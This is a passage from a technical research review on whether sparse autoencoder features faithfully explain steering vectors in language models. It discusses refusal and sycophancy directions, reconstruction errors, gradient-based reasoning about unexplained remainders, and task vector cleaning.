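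Other refusal directions have also been easy to approximate. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) rebuilt refusal directions from a selection of refusal-related features, and the results typically had cosine similarities of 0.85–0.97 with the originals. Even after the best possible rescaling, a cosine similarity of 0.97 leaves 6% of the squared length in the remainder, and 0.85 leaves 28%. Gao and colleagues found nearly all of an edit's effect in 15% of its squared length, so a remainder of 28% could contain most of the effect.

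A feature's rank on the list also doesn't show how much it matters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) ranks the features of a refusal direction by encoding the direction, comparing it with the decoder's directions, and taking differences in activation. It finds seven features, most of them for polite, hedging or apologetic language. Only one promotes the opening word that carries the causal effect ("as" in English). That feature ranks fourth at separating refusals from wrong answers, so keeping only the top three would drop it.

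When Conmy and Nanda applied subtraction to the wedding vector, the result steered worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. Later work has mostly edited the list of differences to improve the steering. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens and features that respond most to the start-of-text marker. They keep a few of the largest positive and negative differences, then compute a vector that should produce those changes in the model's features.

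On Gemma 2 2B, Soo and colleagues' vectors averaged 0.47 over nine tasks, compared with 0.22 for the plain difference vectors, on a score that multiplies success at the target behaviour by coherence. For steering towards London, the scores were 0.52 and 0.03. These are good results for a method presented as a way to make better edits. But a vector that makes the model talk about London can hardly explain one that mostly fails to. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the new vectors scored lower than the plain ones on four of the nine tasks, so we also can't predict which of the two will score higher.

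### Refusal and sycophancy in Phi-3 Mini

Another 2024 study, which Kissane and colleagues cite as related work, used gradient pursuit on actual steering vectors in Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. For a direction associated with refusal, the method found two features that both looked related to refusal, one of which seemed to be more active on apologies. On the researchers' measure, the sum of these two features worked better than the original direction and nearly as well as a vector they had optimised for the purpose. It also didn't reduce the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

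Subtracting the average encodings of harmless and harmful texts ranked the same two features highest. FISTA, another iterative solver, also selected them when the researchers tuned it to return two features. This agreement makes it unlikely that the features are an artifact of gradient pursuit, but it doesn't show that their sum fully accounts for the original direction. If leaving out the rest of the direction improves the result, that remainder was probably diluting or opposing the effect, and someone reading only the two features' labels wouldn't know it existed.

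The researchers also varied the number of features, k. The rebuilt vector was closest to the original at k = 3 but performed best at k = 4, so choosing k by distance would have selected a different explanation from choosing it by behaviour. With an exact refit, adding a fourth feature can't increase the distance, so the approximate refit or the clipping of negative weights might explain why k = 3 was closest. These differences come from 100 samples and one safety classifier, and the original direction was itself a rough estimate, which made it easier to outperform. The researchers doubted that the results were robust.

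The method worked less well for sycophancy. The researchers made a vector from multiple-choice questions with sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and rebuilt it from three features. They then told the model that everyone should eat candy for every meal and asked whether it agreed. Without steering, it disagreed. With the original vector, it said yes and called this consistent with a healthy diet. With the rebuilt vector, it began "Yes, I agree" but then said that candy for every meal was *not* a good idea. The three features had preserved the agreeable opening but not the change of opinion. The vectors also differed at high strengths, where the original produced gibberish and the rebuilt one didn't.

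The features were hard to interpret. One seemed to respond to repeated phrases, but when the researchers used it to choose answers to multiple-choice questions in a general knowledge test, 56.1% of the choices were correct, compared with 68.8% for the model itself. Accuracy with the feature was much lower on a second set of questions. Perhaps the sycophancy vector partly encodes whether an answer is correct, since sycophantic answers are often wrong. In Gemma and Gemma 2, the researchers found no small combination of features that reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering.

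### A dictionary made for the edit

If an existing dictionary lacks the right directions, one can train a new one. In their method, Steering Vector Dissection, Hiramatsu and colleagues train a 16-feature SAE for activation differences.

Their labels are also better suited to explaining an edit, because they describe how steering along a feature's direction changes the model's answers to ten instructions, rather than the text on which the feature is active. A judge then checks each label against steered answers to 128 new instructions. Further judging removes features that are irrelevant to the dataset, poorly described by their labels, or duplicates of others.

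To measure whether a vector pushes towards one concept or many, Hiramatsu and colleagues steer with it on 128 instructions. A judge names the most prominent new concept in each set of answers, and the score is the average similarity between the names. For biomedical text and layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B, the plain steering vector scored 0.185, while the four surviving features averaged 0.331. The features had the higher average in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. The exception was a vector made from unsafe and safe answers, also at layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.504 against the features' 0.438 because it pushed narrowly towards cyberattacks. This exception disappeared with another random seed.

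Some of the improvement comes from the filter, which selects partly for consistency. In the control with 16 randomly chosen training differences, those that passed the filter averaged 0.209 in the first biomedical setting, so the filter accounts for about a sixth of the gain from 0.185 to 0.331. At layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B, it accounts for nearly all the gain, since the plain vector scored 0.143, the random differences that passed the filter 0.389, and the SAE's features 0.406. The SAE has a clearer advantage in how many directions passed the filter, with 36 across the eight settings against 13 random ones.

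Hiramatsu and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions accounting for as much of the differences as possible. Its directions scored higher than the SAE's in five of the eight settings, but their labels were different. For the vector from unsafe and safe answers at layer 23 of Llama, the SAE's surviving features concerned disruption, emotional grooming, hacking and explosives, while the only surviving direction from singular value decomposition concerned the use of the word "online". We can't tell from the consistency score which list better describes the vector, because the score tests each direction separately and doesn't compare the whole list with v. Hiramatsu and colleagues accept that their decomposition isn't unique. A new seed gives broadly similar but not identical concepts, and in the setting where they tried raising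 the number of features from 16 to 128, the number that survived rose from 7 to 33.

The features in an explanation of v must also add up to something that acts like v, but the only available test measured how close the SAE's reconstruction is to v. Hiramatsu and colleagues rescaled each plain steering vector to the typical length of the training differences and ran it through the SAE. The output had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, which leaves about 8% of the squared length unexplained. Between 9 and 14 of the 16 features were active in these reconstructions, but only 2 to 7 per setting had passed the filter. The sum of the features with accepted labels must therefore leave out more than the full reconstruction does, but how much more is unknown.

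The labels also describe each direction at full strength, because Hiramatsu and colleagues scaled every feature to between 80% and 100% of the length of an average activation when labelling it, whatever its share of v. A feature that at that strength makes the model discuss cell signalling may have no noticeable effect as a minor part of the original vector. They report no experiment that steers with the weighted sum, so we don't know how much of v's effect it reproduces.

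## What the explanation leaves out

Closeness to v is a poor guide to an explanation's effect because distance weights all directions in activation space equally, but the model is far more sensitive to some than to others. How much an explanation loses therefore depends on the direction of the remainder r as well as its length.

### Why a small remainder can matter

Let m be a behavioural measure, such as the log-odds that the model refuses a request. Write g for the gradient of m at the layer where the edit goes in. Each entry of g is the rate at which m rises as the corresponding entry of the activation increases. For a small edit,

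change in m ≈ g·v = g·v-hat + g·r

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approximation for all of a model's output scores at once, with a matrix of derivatives in place of g. The explanation includes the first term, g·v-hat, but omits the second.

Suppose again that activations have only two dimensions, and let

v = (0.949, 0.316), v-hat = (0.949, 0), g = (0.2, 2)

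The explanation keeps the first entry of v and drops the second, which preserves 90% of the squared length. The effects are

g·v = 0.2 × 0.949 + 2 × 0.316 = 0.822

g·v-hat = 0.2 × 0.949 = 0.190

so the recovered effect is 0.23. The remainder has a tenth of the squared length and 77% of the effect.

Part of the reason is that squared length makes a remainder look small, since a tenth of the squared length is almost a third of the length. The rest comes from the angles. The share of the effect that the explanation loses is

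(g·r) / (g·v) = (‖r‖ / ‖v‖) × cos(g, r) / cos(g, v)

which here is 0.316 × 0.995 / 0.409, or 0.77. The share can become very large when cos(g, v) is small. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient, and even an effective edit may have a low cosine with it. If that cosine is 0.05, a remainder with a tenth of the squared length needs a cosine of only 0.16 to carry the whole effect. The remainder can also point against the gradient, in which case v-hat is stronger than v. This may be what happened with the refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, where two features worked better than the original.

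The fitting methods do nothing to prevent such losses. Least squares makes r perpendicular to the chosen features, but keeping the effect requires r to be perpendicular to g, which the fit does not use.

Sparsity also favours concentrated effects over diffuse ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) models an activation as one stable direction, which represents a cue, plus a behavioural part spread evenly over many dimensions. It proves that sparse decoding finds the cue but recovers a share of the behavioural part that shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows and the number of features stays fixed. For example, if a vector is spread at random over 1,000 perpendicular directions, its ten largest entries hold only about 8% of its squared length. If an edit combines one clear concept with a diffuse change, a short explanation will therefore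 name the concept, even if the diffuse change causes most of the edit's effect.

### Where the linear estimate stops

The estimate g·v holds only for small edits, and researchers usually steer with large ones. Suppose that the log-odds of refusal respond exactly linearly to the two vectors above, and that the unedited model refuses 12% of requests. Multiplying both vectors by the same number gives:

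| Multiplier | Refusals with v | Refusals with v-hat | Recovered effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 14% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 100% | 47% | 0.40 |
| 30 | 100% | 98% | 0.97 |

At a multiplier of 30, the explanation looks nearly perfect, but only because the original edit can't raise the refusal rate above 100%. When an edit is strong enough to saturate the measure, a high recovered effect is therefore weak evidence that the remainder is harmless.

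The model's internal response is also nonlinear. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed activations in the smallest GPT-2 model along various directions, by distances of up to 101. Two activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. They measured the change in the model's next-token predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Typically, KL divergence stayed nearly flat for small pushes, then rose roughly in a straight line as the distance increased.

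A flat start comes partly from the measure, because KL divergence can't fall below zero and so has no slope where nothing has changed. But *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports plateaus around real activations and none around artificial ones assembled from SAE features, a difference the measure alone can't explain.

Plateaus make it hard to divide an effect between v-hat and r. Each could be too weak to leave the plateau alone, and so have little effect, even though their sum leaves it easily. In that case it makes no sense to ask which of them caused the change. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) gives some idea of how far feature effects are from adding up. It studies how steering changes a model's performance on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Predictions that used only the separate effect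 of each feature left an estimated residual of 0.64, and including interactions between pairs of features reduced it to 0.39.

### Anger and weddings in GPT-2 XL

Conmy and Nanda tested how well features could replace two steering vectors in GPT-2 XL, an old and fairly small language model. They measured success by the proportion of the model's continuations that contained a word from a target list, such as words about weddings. They measured damage by the model's average loss when predicting ordinary text with the vector added. Loss is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

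A larger multiplier usually increases both success and damage, so comparing two vectors at one multiplier can be misleading. Conmy and Nanda tried many multipliers for each vector and plotted the frontier, which is the best success rate at each level of damage. One vector clearly beats another if its frontier is higher at every level of damage.

Their SAEs had 131,072 features, of which about 60 were active at a time. Replacing the model's activations with one SAE's reconstructions raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while replacing them with zeros raised it to more than 10. They still didn't consider it a particularly good SAE, because most of its features were never active.

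The anger vector was the activation on "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm", added to prompts that began "I think you're". Conmy and Nanda encoded the activation on the last token of "Anger". The strongest feature, which accounted for 16% of the total activation strength, was plainly about anger. Steering with that feature's direction alone gave a better frontier than steering with the whole vector. Continuations were still mostly coherent at just over 30 times the feature's original strength. Their word list missed "you're a fool", so it undercounted the successes.

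A comparison over many multipliers can hide a difference in strength, as with the image vectors of Rajaram and colleagues, so it is unknown how much of the anger vector's effect the anger feature recovers. However, the frontier suggests that the damage from the rest of the vector outweighs the anger it adds.

The wedding vector was harder to work with. It is the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" minus those on "I do not talk about weddings constantly", with a separate vector for each token position. The negative sentence is two tokens longer, so the positive one had to be padded with two spaces, and the words don't line up. In the last position, for example, the edit is the activation on a space minus the activation on "constantly".

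Once Conmy and Nanda ignored features that are active on most text, nearly all the remaining strong features were easy to interpret. On the word "weddings", they found two wedding features with strengths of 63 and 37. They also found features for "talk", "about" and "constantly", and others active after phrases like "talking about". On the padding, they found features for spaces, the strongest at 64. Many of these features were about single words, which may make them less useful for steering.

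Encoding both sentences and subtracting one encoding from the other, while keeping every feature, gave the somewhat worse vector described earlier. Conmy and Nanda also tried keeping only the positive sentence's features that they could interpret: three for weddings, two for "constantly", and those for talking about something. The resulting vector was much worse than the original, with a worse frontier throughout, even though this list reads like a good explanation of the edit.

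To find out what was missing, Conmy and Nanda narrowed the edit to its last three positions and started with the ten strongest features of the positive sentence at each position. Steering improved much more when they also included the three or five strongest features active on the negative sentence but not the positive one. The first three seemed to represent the subtracted word "constantly". Few readers of the feature list would guess that subtracting "constantly" helps a model talk about weddings. Conmy and Nanda didn't know why it did, but suggested that the features might affect the model in some unexpected way or that the frontier might be a limited measure.

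The hand-picked list failed because its features were chosen for being readable and relevant to weddings, and such features can have little effect on the output. The gradient argument allows for this, although nobody measured the gradients here.

### Trimming an edit instead of replacing it

Features were more useful for the wedding vector when Conmy and Nanda kept most of the original. They removed only its component along the directions of two space features, which were there only because of the padding. The resulting vector had a better frontier than the original.

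Replacing an edit with its explanation discards every part of the edit that has no label. Trimming removes only the directions the researcher chooses, so it keeps r except for any part that lies along those directions. In the two-dimensional example, replacing v with its first entry keeps 90% of the squared length and 23% of the effect. Removing the first entry keeps 10% of the squared length and 77% of the effect.

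Like the repair by Hiramatsu and colleagues, the trim only requires the labels of the removed features to be right. Removing the space features would still help if all the wedding features had misleading labels, so a successful trim is no evidence for the rest of the explanation. The trim also leaves in place any side effects that come from r.

Trimming can do harm when features overlap. If the researcher removes a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with a useful feature, that feature loses a quarter of its squared length.

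### What SAEs get wrong on ordinary activations

The full reconstruction of the wedding vector steered worse than the original vector at medium strengths, even though it kept every feature. The loss must have come from the SAE's errors, and much of what we know about these errors comes from studying ordinary activations.

Wes Gurnee reported in March 2024 that SAE errors are pathological, in that they disturb a model more than their size would suggest. As Lee and Heimersheim recount, Gurnee found that replacing activations in GPT-2 with their SAE reconstructions changed the next-token predictions much more than replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals.

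Lee and Heimersheim got the same result but thought the random points were too easy a comparison. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random direction mostly misses the high-variance ones. Earlier work tried to fix this by pushing an activation towards another one, but this made the comparison too hard, because subtracting the original activation is disruptive in itself. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, which were either real or generated with a realistic mean and covariance. These pushes changed the predictions about as much as SAE errors did. The match was close in layer 6 and looser in some other layers, so part of Gurnee's result may still hold.

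The reply is a weaker defense of feature explanations than of SAEs. A steering vector is itself a difference between activations, so whatever an explanation leaves out of it is most naturally compared with the directions that Lee and Heimersheim used. Those directions affect the model more than uniformly random ones, so someone who estimates the remainder's effect from that of a random vector of the same length will tend to underestimate it.

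Some SAEs in the same experiments were trained to preserve the model's predictions as well as, or instead of, its activations. Their error vectors were long but changed the predictions very little until Lee and Heimersheim extended them past a length of about 50, beyond which the effect rose steeply. An SAE's reconstruction can therefore differ greatly from the activation and still largely preserve the model's behaviour, if the errors lie where the model is insensitive to changes.

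Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the errors have structure by trying to predict each error from the activation that produced it, using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, at 70–95% of its variance. SAEs thus tend to miss the same things repeatedly, and Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

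This has a consequence for edits. Write the error on an activation x as

e(x) = Bx + c + n(x)

where B and c are the linear prediction and n(x) is what it fails to predict. The remainder from encoding the prompts and subtracting, which is the difference between the average errors, then becomes

r = Bv + mean n(a+) − mean n(a−)

The constant c cancels, but averaging over more prompts does not remove the term Bv. If the edit lies mainly in a subspace that the SAE has not learned, the explanation will always leave out most of the edit.

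Larger dictionaries reduce only part of the error. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, with the number of active features held about constant, the linearly predictable error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the variance. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. Using gradient pursuit to improve the fit reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

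Leaving out the nonlinear error makes the model's predictions worse. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well, and its features scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. Adding more features of the same kind may therefore never account for some of what an explanation leaves out.

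Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how well features predict behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* compares six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B on three simple tasks. The share of variance an SAE left unexplained barely correlated (−0.11 to −0.01) with how often predictions got the sign of a combined effect wrong. A measure of how badly separate feature effects account for their joint effect correlated more strongly (0.27 to 0.43).

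### Errors along and across the gradient

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to choose which activations an SAE learns from. For every token, it estimates which layer's activation matters most to the prediction by taking the dot product of the activation with the gradient, then trains a single SAE on the selected activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, putting the SAE's reconstructions into the model lowered the loss by 0.20, so the model predicted text better with the SAE's errors than without them.

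To find out why, Zeng and colleagues split each error into a part parallel to the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and added each part back to the reconstruction separately. The loss was 3.778 with the reconstruction alone, 3.667 with the parallel part added, and 4.108 with the perpendicular part added. The SAE had therefore left out a parallel part that helped predictions and a perpendicular part that made them worse, and the perpendicular part had the larger effect on the loss.

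The perpendicular part had three times the effect of the parallel part, although the linear estimate predicted it would have none, since its dot product with the gradient is zero by construction. Errors of this size are evidently too large for the linear estimate to be accurate. A small value of g·r therefore doesn't show that the remainder is safe to ignore, though the gradient can still show that a remainder is likely to matter.

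A reconstruction can also predict text better without preserving what the model does. ScopeSAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than a standard SAE's did, with a KL divergence of 495 against 109 on the scale that Zeng and colleagues use. When they retrained the decoder to keep the predictions close to the original model's, the divergence fell to 98 but the loss rose to 0.07 above the original model's, so the improvement had depended on changing the model's predictions.

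### Keeping what has no label

When a researcher wants to change a model through its features, there is a simple way to avoid adding the SAE's errors. Encode the activation h to get the feature strengths z, change some of them to get z', and compute

h' = h + Dec(z') − Dec(z)

where Dec is the decoder. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, use this form for models that control robots. *Steering LLMs?* writes the same edit as Dec(z') + e, where e = h − Dec(z) is the SAE's error on h. The decoder's bias cancels in the subtraction, so the activation changes only along the chosen features' directions. Whatever the SAE failed to represent stays as it was.

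Jin and colleagues also show how much can go wrong without this precaution. One of their SAEs, for layer 16 of the robot model OpenVLA, explained 99.9% of the variance in activations. OpenVLA normally completed 68% of its tasks, but it completed none when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the activations. Attempts typically ended with the robot barely moving. OpenVLA expresses each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 levels. Jin and colleagues suggest that small errors change the chosen levels and then compound as the robot moves. Another model, π0.5, succeeded in at least 95% of attempts with reconstructions at any of the layers they tested, including one where the SAE explained only 95.9% of the variance.

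One compromise is to include only a fraction of the SAE's error. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers vision models by taking the difference between an SAE's reconstruction of an image's embedding and an average embedding, multiplying it by α, and adding the result to the original embedding. This also multiplies the SAE's error by α, so a weak edit adds little of it.

All these methods preserve e, which belongs to the *activation*. They don't bring back r, which belongs to the *edit*, so a researcher who adds v-hat to an intact activation still loses the effect of r. The same algebra does work on the edit itself, though. To change the weights in an explanation from w to w' without losing r, use

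v' = v + Σ (w'_i − w_i) d_i

Setting a weight to zero in this formula is another way to trim.

Someone who only wants to describe a computation can keep the unexplained part by listing it separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this in attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the next token on a single prompt. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of some of a model's layers instead of rebuilding activations. When these predictions replaced the true outputs in a small language model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the true and predicted outputs, so that the results match the original model's exactly. Each difference appears in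 the graph as an unlabeled *error node*, with arrows leading out but none leading in.

An explanation of a steering vector could include r in the same way. In the two-dimensional example, it would list one labelled feature with 23% of the estimated effect and one unlabelled item with 77%, so readers would see that the label is not a full account.

Error nodes also let researchers measure how much of a graph is unexplained. For one graph, built with ten million features, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61, meaning that 61% of the influence on the output can be traced back through features to the words of the prompt. The graph's completeness score, which gives partial credit when only some of a node's inputs come from error nodes, was 0.80. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "dark matter" both for influence that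 passes through error nodes and for the unexplained variance that Engels and colleagues studied. These two quantities can differ widely for the same reason that squared length and effect can.

Sometimes the error nodes contain nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed features related to refusal at the start of the answer, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features.

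The exact match between the corrected model and the original is also little evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes would produce it with any features. A better test is to make the same change in both models and compare their responses. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Similarly, when an explanation of a steering vector v lists r, its parts add up to v by definition, so the exact sum is little evidence that its features are right.

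## Optimising the features to match the behaviour

If an explanation loses an edit's effect, researchers can adjust the feature weights until the rebuilt vector reproduces that effect, rather than trying to match the original vector. Kharlapenko and colleagues did this for task vectors, first in an August 2024 post, *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, and then in their 2025 paper, where they called it *task vector cleaning*. The rebuilt vector often improves task performance more than the original does, so the labels describe a different vector from the one they were meant to explain.

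### How task vector cleaning works

Encoding a task vector works better than encoding the corrigibility vector, because the task vector is an average of activations with nothing subtracted and so still contains the shift that the encoder's bias offsets. But in Phi-3 Mini, the encoder returned about 100 active features for a task vector, and only a few clearly concerned the task. For the antonym task, one of these was active on a sentence about successful and unsuccessful employees, and another on code that declared a list of likes and then a list of hates. Many of the other features responded to repeated patterns or were *dense*, meaning active on a large share of all text. For some vectors, the 30 or so strongest features were dense, and gradient pursuit picks the strongest first.

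Cleaning treats the encoder's output as a first draft. Write θ for the list of feature weights. The method sets θ to the encoding of v, decodes it into a vector, and adds that vector at the arrow of prompts without examples, such as "fast →". It then measures the model's loss on the correct answers, written NLL for negative log-likelihood. Gradient descent adjusts θ to reduce

L(θ) = NLL(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

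where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and λ sets the price of keeping them. Kharlapenko and colleagues train on 24 pairs of words and test on 24 others. The search stops once the number of active features has stayed the same for 50 steps. On Gemma 1 2B this takes 100–200 steps, or about 40 seconds.

The penalty pushes every weight towards zero, so a feature keeps its place only by reducing the loss. At a minimum of L, every feature with a positive weight satisfies

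−∂NLL/∂θ_i = λ

This means that slightly increasing the feature's weight would lower the loss at exactly the rate λ. For a feature with a weight of zero, the rate is at most λ. Neither condition includes the original vector v, which is used only as the starting point. Nothing in L rewards staying near v or reproducing its effect.

Suppose a dictionary has only two features: A, which helps with a task, and B, which interferes with it. Let their weights be a and b, the loss be ½(a − 4)² + ½b², and λ be 0.5. The minimum of L is then at a = 3.5 and b = 0, wherever the search begins.

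| Vector | Weight of A | Weight of B | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Helpful edit | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Harmful edit | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Cleaned version of either edit | 3.5 | 0 | 0.125 |

Cleaning gives the same explanation, 3.5A, for an edit that helps with the task and for one that makes the model worse than no edit. The explanation omits B in both cases, although B is what makes the second edit harmful.

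In a real model, the starting point does matter. When Kharlapenko and colleagues started from random weights, the method failed. The encoding of v apparently supplies the candidate features for the search, and the 2024 post describes the result as confined to a subspace of 10 to 100 dimensions. So cleaning starts from features that the encoder found in v, but which of them it keeps, and how much of each it uses, depends on the task.

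### What cleaning achieves

Without cleaning, the rebuilt task vectors worked poorly. In Phi-3, encoding and decoding the vector for translating English words into Spanish almost completely destroyed its effect, and the antonym vector kept only some of its effect. A single antonym feature worked nearly as well as the whole reconstruction. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried gradient pursuit with targets of 5, 20 and 40 features, but couldn't get a short list that kept a strong effect.

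Cleaning reduced the roughly 100 features in Phi-3 to 8–15, and the cleaned vectors performed at least as well as the originals. In Gemma 1 2B, it left 5–15 features for most tasks. Larger sweeps, which added Gemma 2 2B and 9B and several SAE sizes, removed 50–80% of the active features while maintaining the effect on the loss. The method worked better with SAEs that have more features active at a time, perhaps because these offer more candidates.

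Cleaned vectors also worked in much earlier layers of Phi-3 than the originals, which had little effect before about layer 13 for antonyms and about layer 17 for translation. The features were harder to interpret in those earlier layers. In Gemma 1 2B the advantage was less clear, since cleaned vectors performed about as well as the originals up to layer 14.

A test of transfer is harder to judge. Kharlapenko and colleagues took the vector for translating single words into Spanish and applied it to whole sentences. The loss was 18.125 with the original vector and 14.68 with the cleaned one. If these are sums over a sentence, the cleaned vector made the correct translation about 31 times more probable. If they are averages per token, both vectors did worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of 10.4 with Phi-3's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens.

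Cleaning left a few dense features in place, and removing them significantly weakened the vector. Even the optimised explanation therefore depends on features whose labels have no evident connection to the task.

### A better vector is a different vector

If the cleaned vector v-hat gives a lower loss than v, the two vectors must differ. Adding the remainder r to v-hat restores v and raises the loss, so r hinders the task. No label on the cleaned list describes this effect.

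In their paper, Kharlapenko and colleagues write that a sparse sum of features approximates task vectors well, but they judge the approximation by its effect on the loss, so a sum that outperforms the original vector counts as a success. The 2024 post more bluntly calls the method a kind of fine-tuning and rates its faithfulness to the original behaviour or task vector as "low".

Cleaning can make an ineffective vector work. To find features that recognise a completed task, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged activations at the answers in their prompts instead of at the arrows. They then gave the model a prompt with one meaningless example, "X → Y", and added the vector at the Y. Vectors collected this way usually had no effect, but the cleaned versions often did. When the original vector had no effect, the cleaned features can't be an explanation of its effect.

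The improvement is also only weak evidence that the features are the right ones, because optimisation helps even without features. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) trained task vectors directly, adjusting every entry to make the correct answers more probable. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors reached an average accuracy of 83.49% over seven tasks, compared with 37.80% for vectors extracted from prompts and slightly under 80% for the model with eight worked examples and no vector. The trained vectors outperformed the extracted ones in every layer, including the early ones. The most striking results of cleaning were better performance and success in earlier layers, and one would expect both from any vector tuned for the task.

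Yang and colleagues also trained five vectors for each task. Vectors for the same task were similar to one another and clearly different from those for most other tasks. This suggests that the result of the search depends mainly on the task, as in the two-feature example.

A further experiment shows how easily a tuned decomposition can look right. In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) split task vectors for classification into three parts. One part raises the scores of all the permitted answers, another separates the correct answer from the rest, and the third is whatever remains. They left the third part unchanged and tuned the weights of the other two, each between 0 and 2, to maximise accuracy. One vector in Llama 3.1 8B, taken from a prompt with a written instruction, went from 0.4% to 84.2% accuracy at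 judging the sentiment of new film reviews.

This jump is weaker evidence for the decomposition than it looks, because when Horiba and colleagues replaced the two meaningful directions with random ones and tuned their weights in the same way, the vectors could improve too. The meaningful directions gave clearly larger gains than the random ones for vectors made from instructions, and a smaller advantage for vectors made from worked examples. So the evidence for the decomposition is the gain from meaningful directions minus the gain from random ones, which is smaller than the full gain over the original vector. A comparable control for cleaning would be to clean the vectors using a dictionary of random directions.

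A small change to L would favour a v-hat that has the same effect as v. One could replace the loss on the correct answers with the KL divergence between the model's predictions with v added and its predictions with v-hat added, and keep the penalty on the weights. A vector that performed the task better than v would then score worse than one that made the same mistakes as v. In the two-feature example, a good explanation of the harmful edit would also have to be harmful.

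### What the features reveal about the model

Even where cleaning describes v inaccurately, it may find features that the model uses to do the task. The best evidence comes from prompts with worked examples, where no vector is added.

Kharlapenko and colleagues call the main group *task-execution features*. In ordinary text, these are most active just before the model completes a task, such as on "and" in "hot and cold" for the antonym feature. In prompts with worked examples, 89.8% of their total activation falls on the arrows. The task vector is an average over the arrows, so these features are active on the activations that went into v, unlike feature 3517 in the case of the corrigibility vector.

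Many of them also work on their own. In Gemma 1 2B, adding one of them at the arrow typically improved one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. Where a feature helped with several tasks, the overlap usually made sense. For example, translation from English into various languages relied on one shared feature. In the cleaned vectors, this feature appeared with others that are active on foreign text and may specify the language. A feature for people's professions also helped with other questions about people.

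The published summary makes the features look somewhat more specific than they are, because it sets small effects to zero and leaves out features with little effect on any task. The features looked less specific when Kharlapenko and colleagues subtracted them at the arrows of prompts with 32 worked examples. The damage spread over more tasks, and features not tied to a particular task also did substantial damage. They concluded that steering alone may not be enough to analyse how the model learns from examples.

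They therefore looked for circuits. For each feature active on prompts with worked examples, they estimated how much switching it off would change the model's score, and kept the features with the largest effects, which included task-execution features. Circuits of about 500 nodes in layers 10 to 17 of the 18-layer model preserved 0.6 of the score on average. When they switched off the most important nodes for one task until its score fell to 0.3, unrelated tasks were mostly unaffected.

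The circuits also contained *task-detection features*, which are active on the answers in the worked examples, where a task has just been completed. Switching these off substantially reduced the activity of the matching task-execution features, although the link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. Cleaning had found the task-detection features in vectors that usually had no effect until cleaning changed them. The cleaned lists therefore did not explain what the original vectors did, but the method did find features that the model uses.

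In another experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues cleaned a task vector for layer 4 of Phi-3, added it at that layer or a lower one, and encoded the resulting activation at layer 18. Of the 25 strongest features, 15 were also among the 25 strongest in the ordinary task vector for layer 18. The researchers took this as a sign that cleaning may use the model's own way of forming task vectors instead of finding some fine-tuning that happens to work. But any two activations at an arrow token will share some dense features, so interpreting this result requires knowing how much vectors for different tasks overlap. Of two antonym features in the ordinary vector's top 25, one rose from 24th place to 14th and the other dropped out.

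Yang and colleagues found that vectors trained without features work in a similar way. Their early-layer vectors looked unrelated to the task when read directly as words, but later layers rotated them towards the words for the answers. So tuned vectors may well work through the model's existing mechanisms, whether or not they are built from features.

### Hand-picked features with tuned weights

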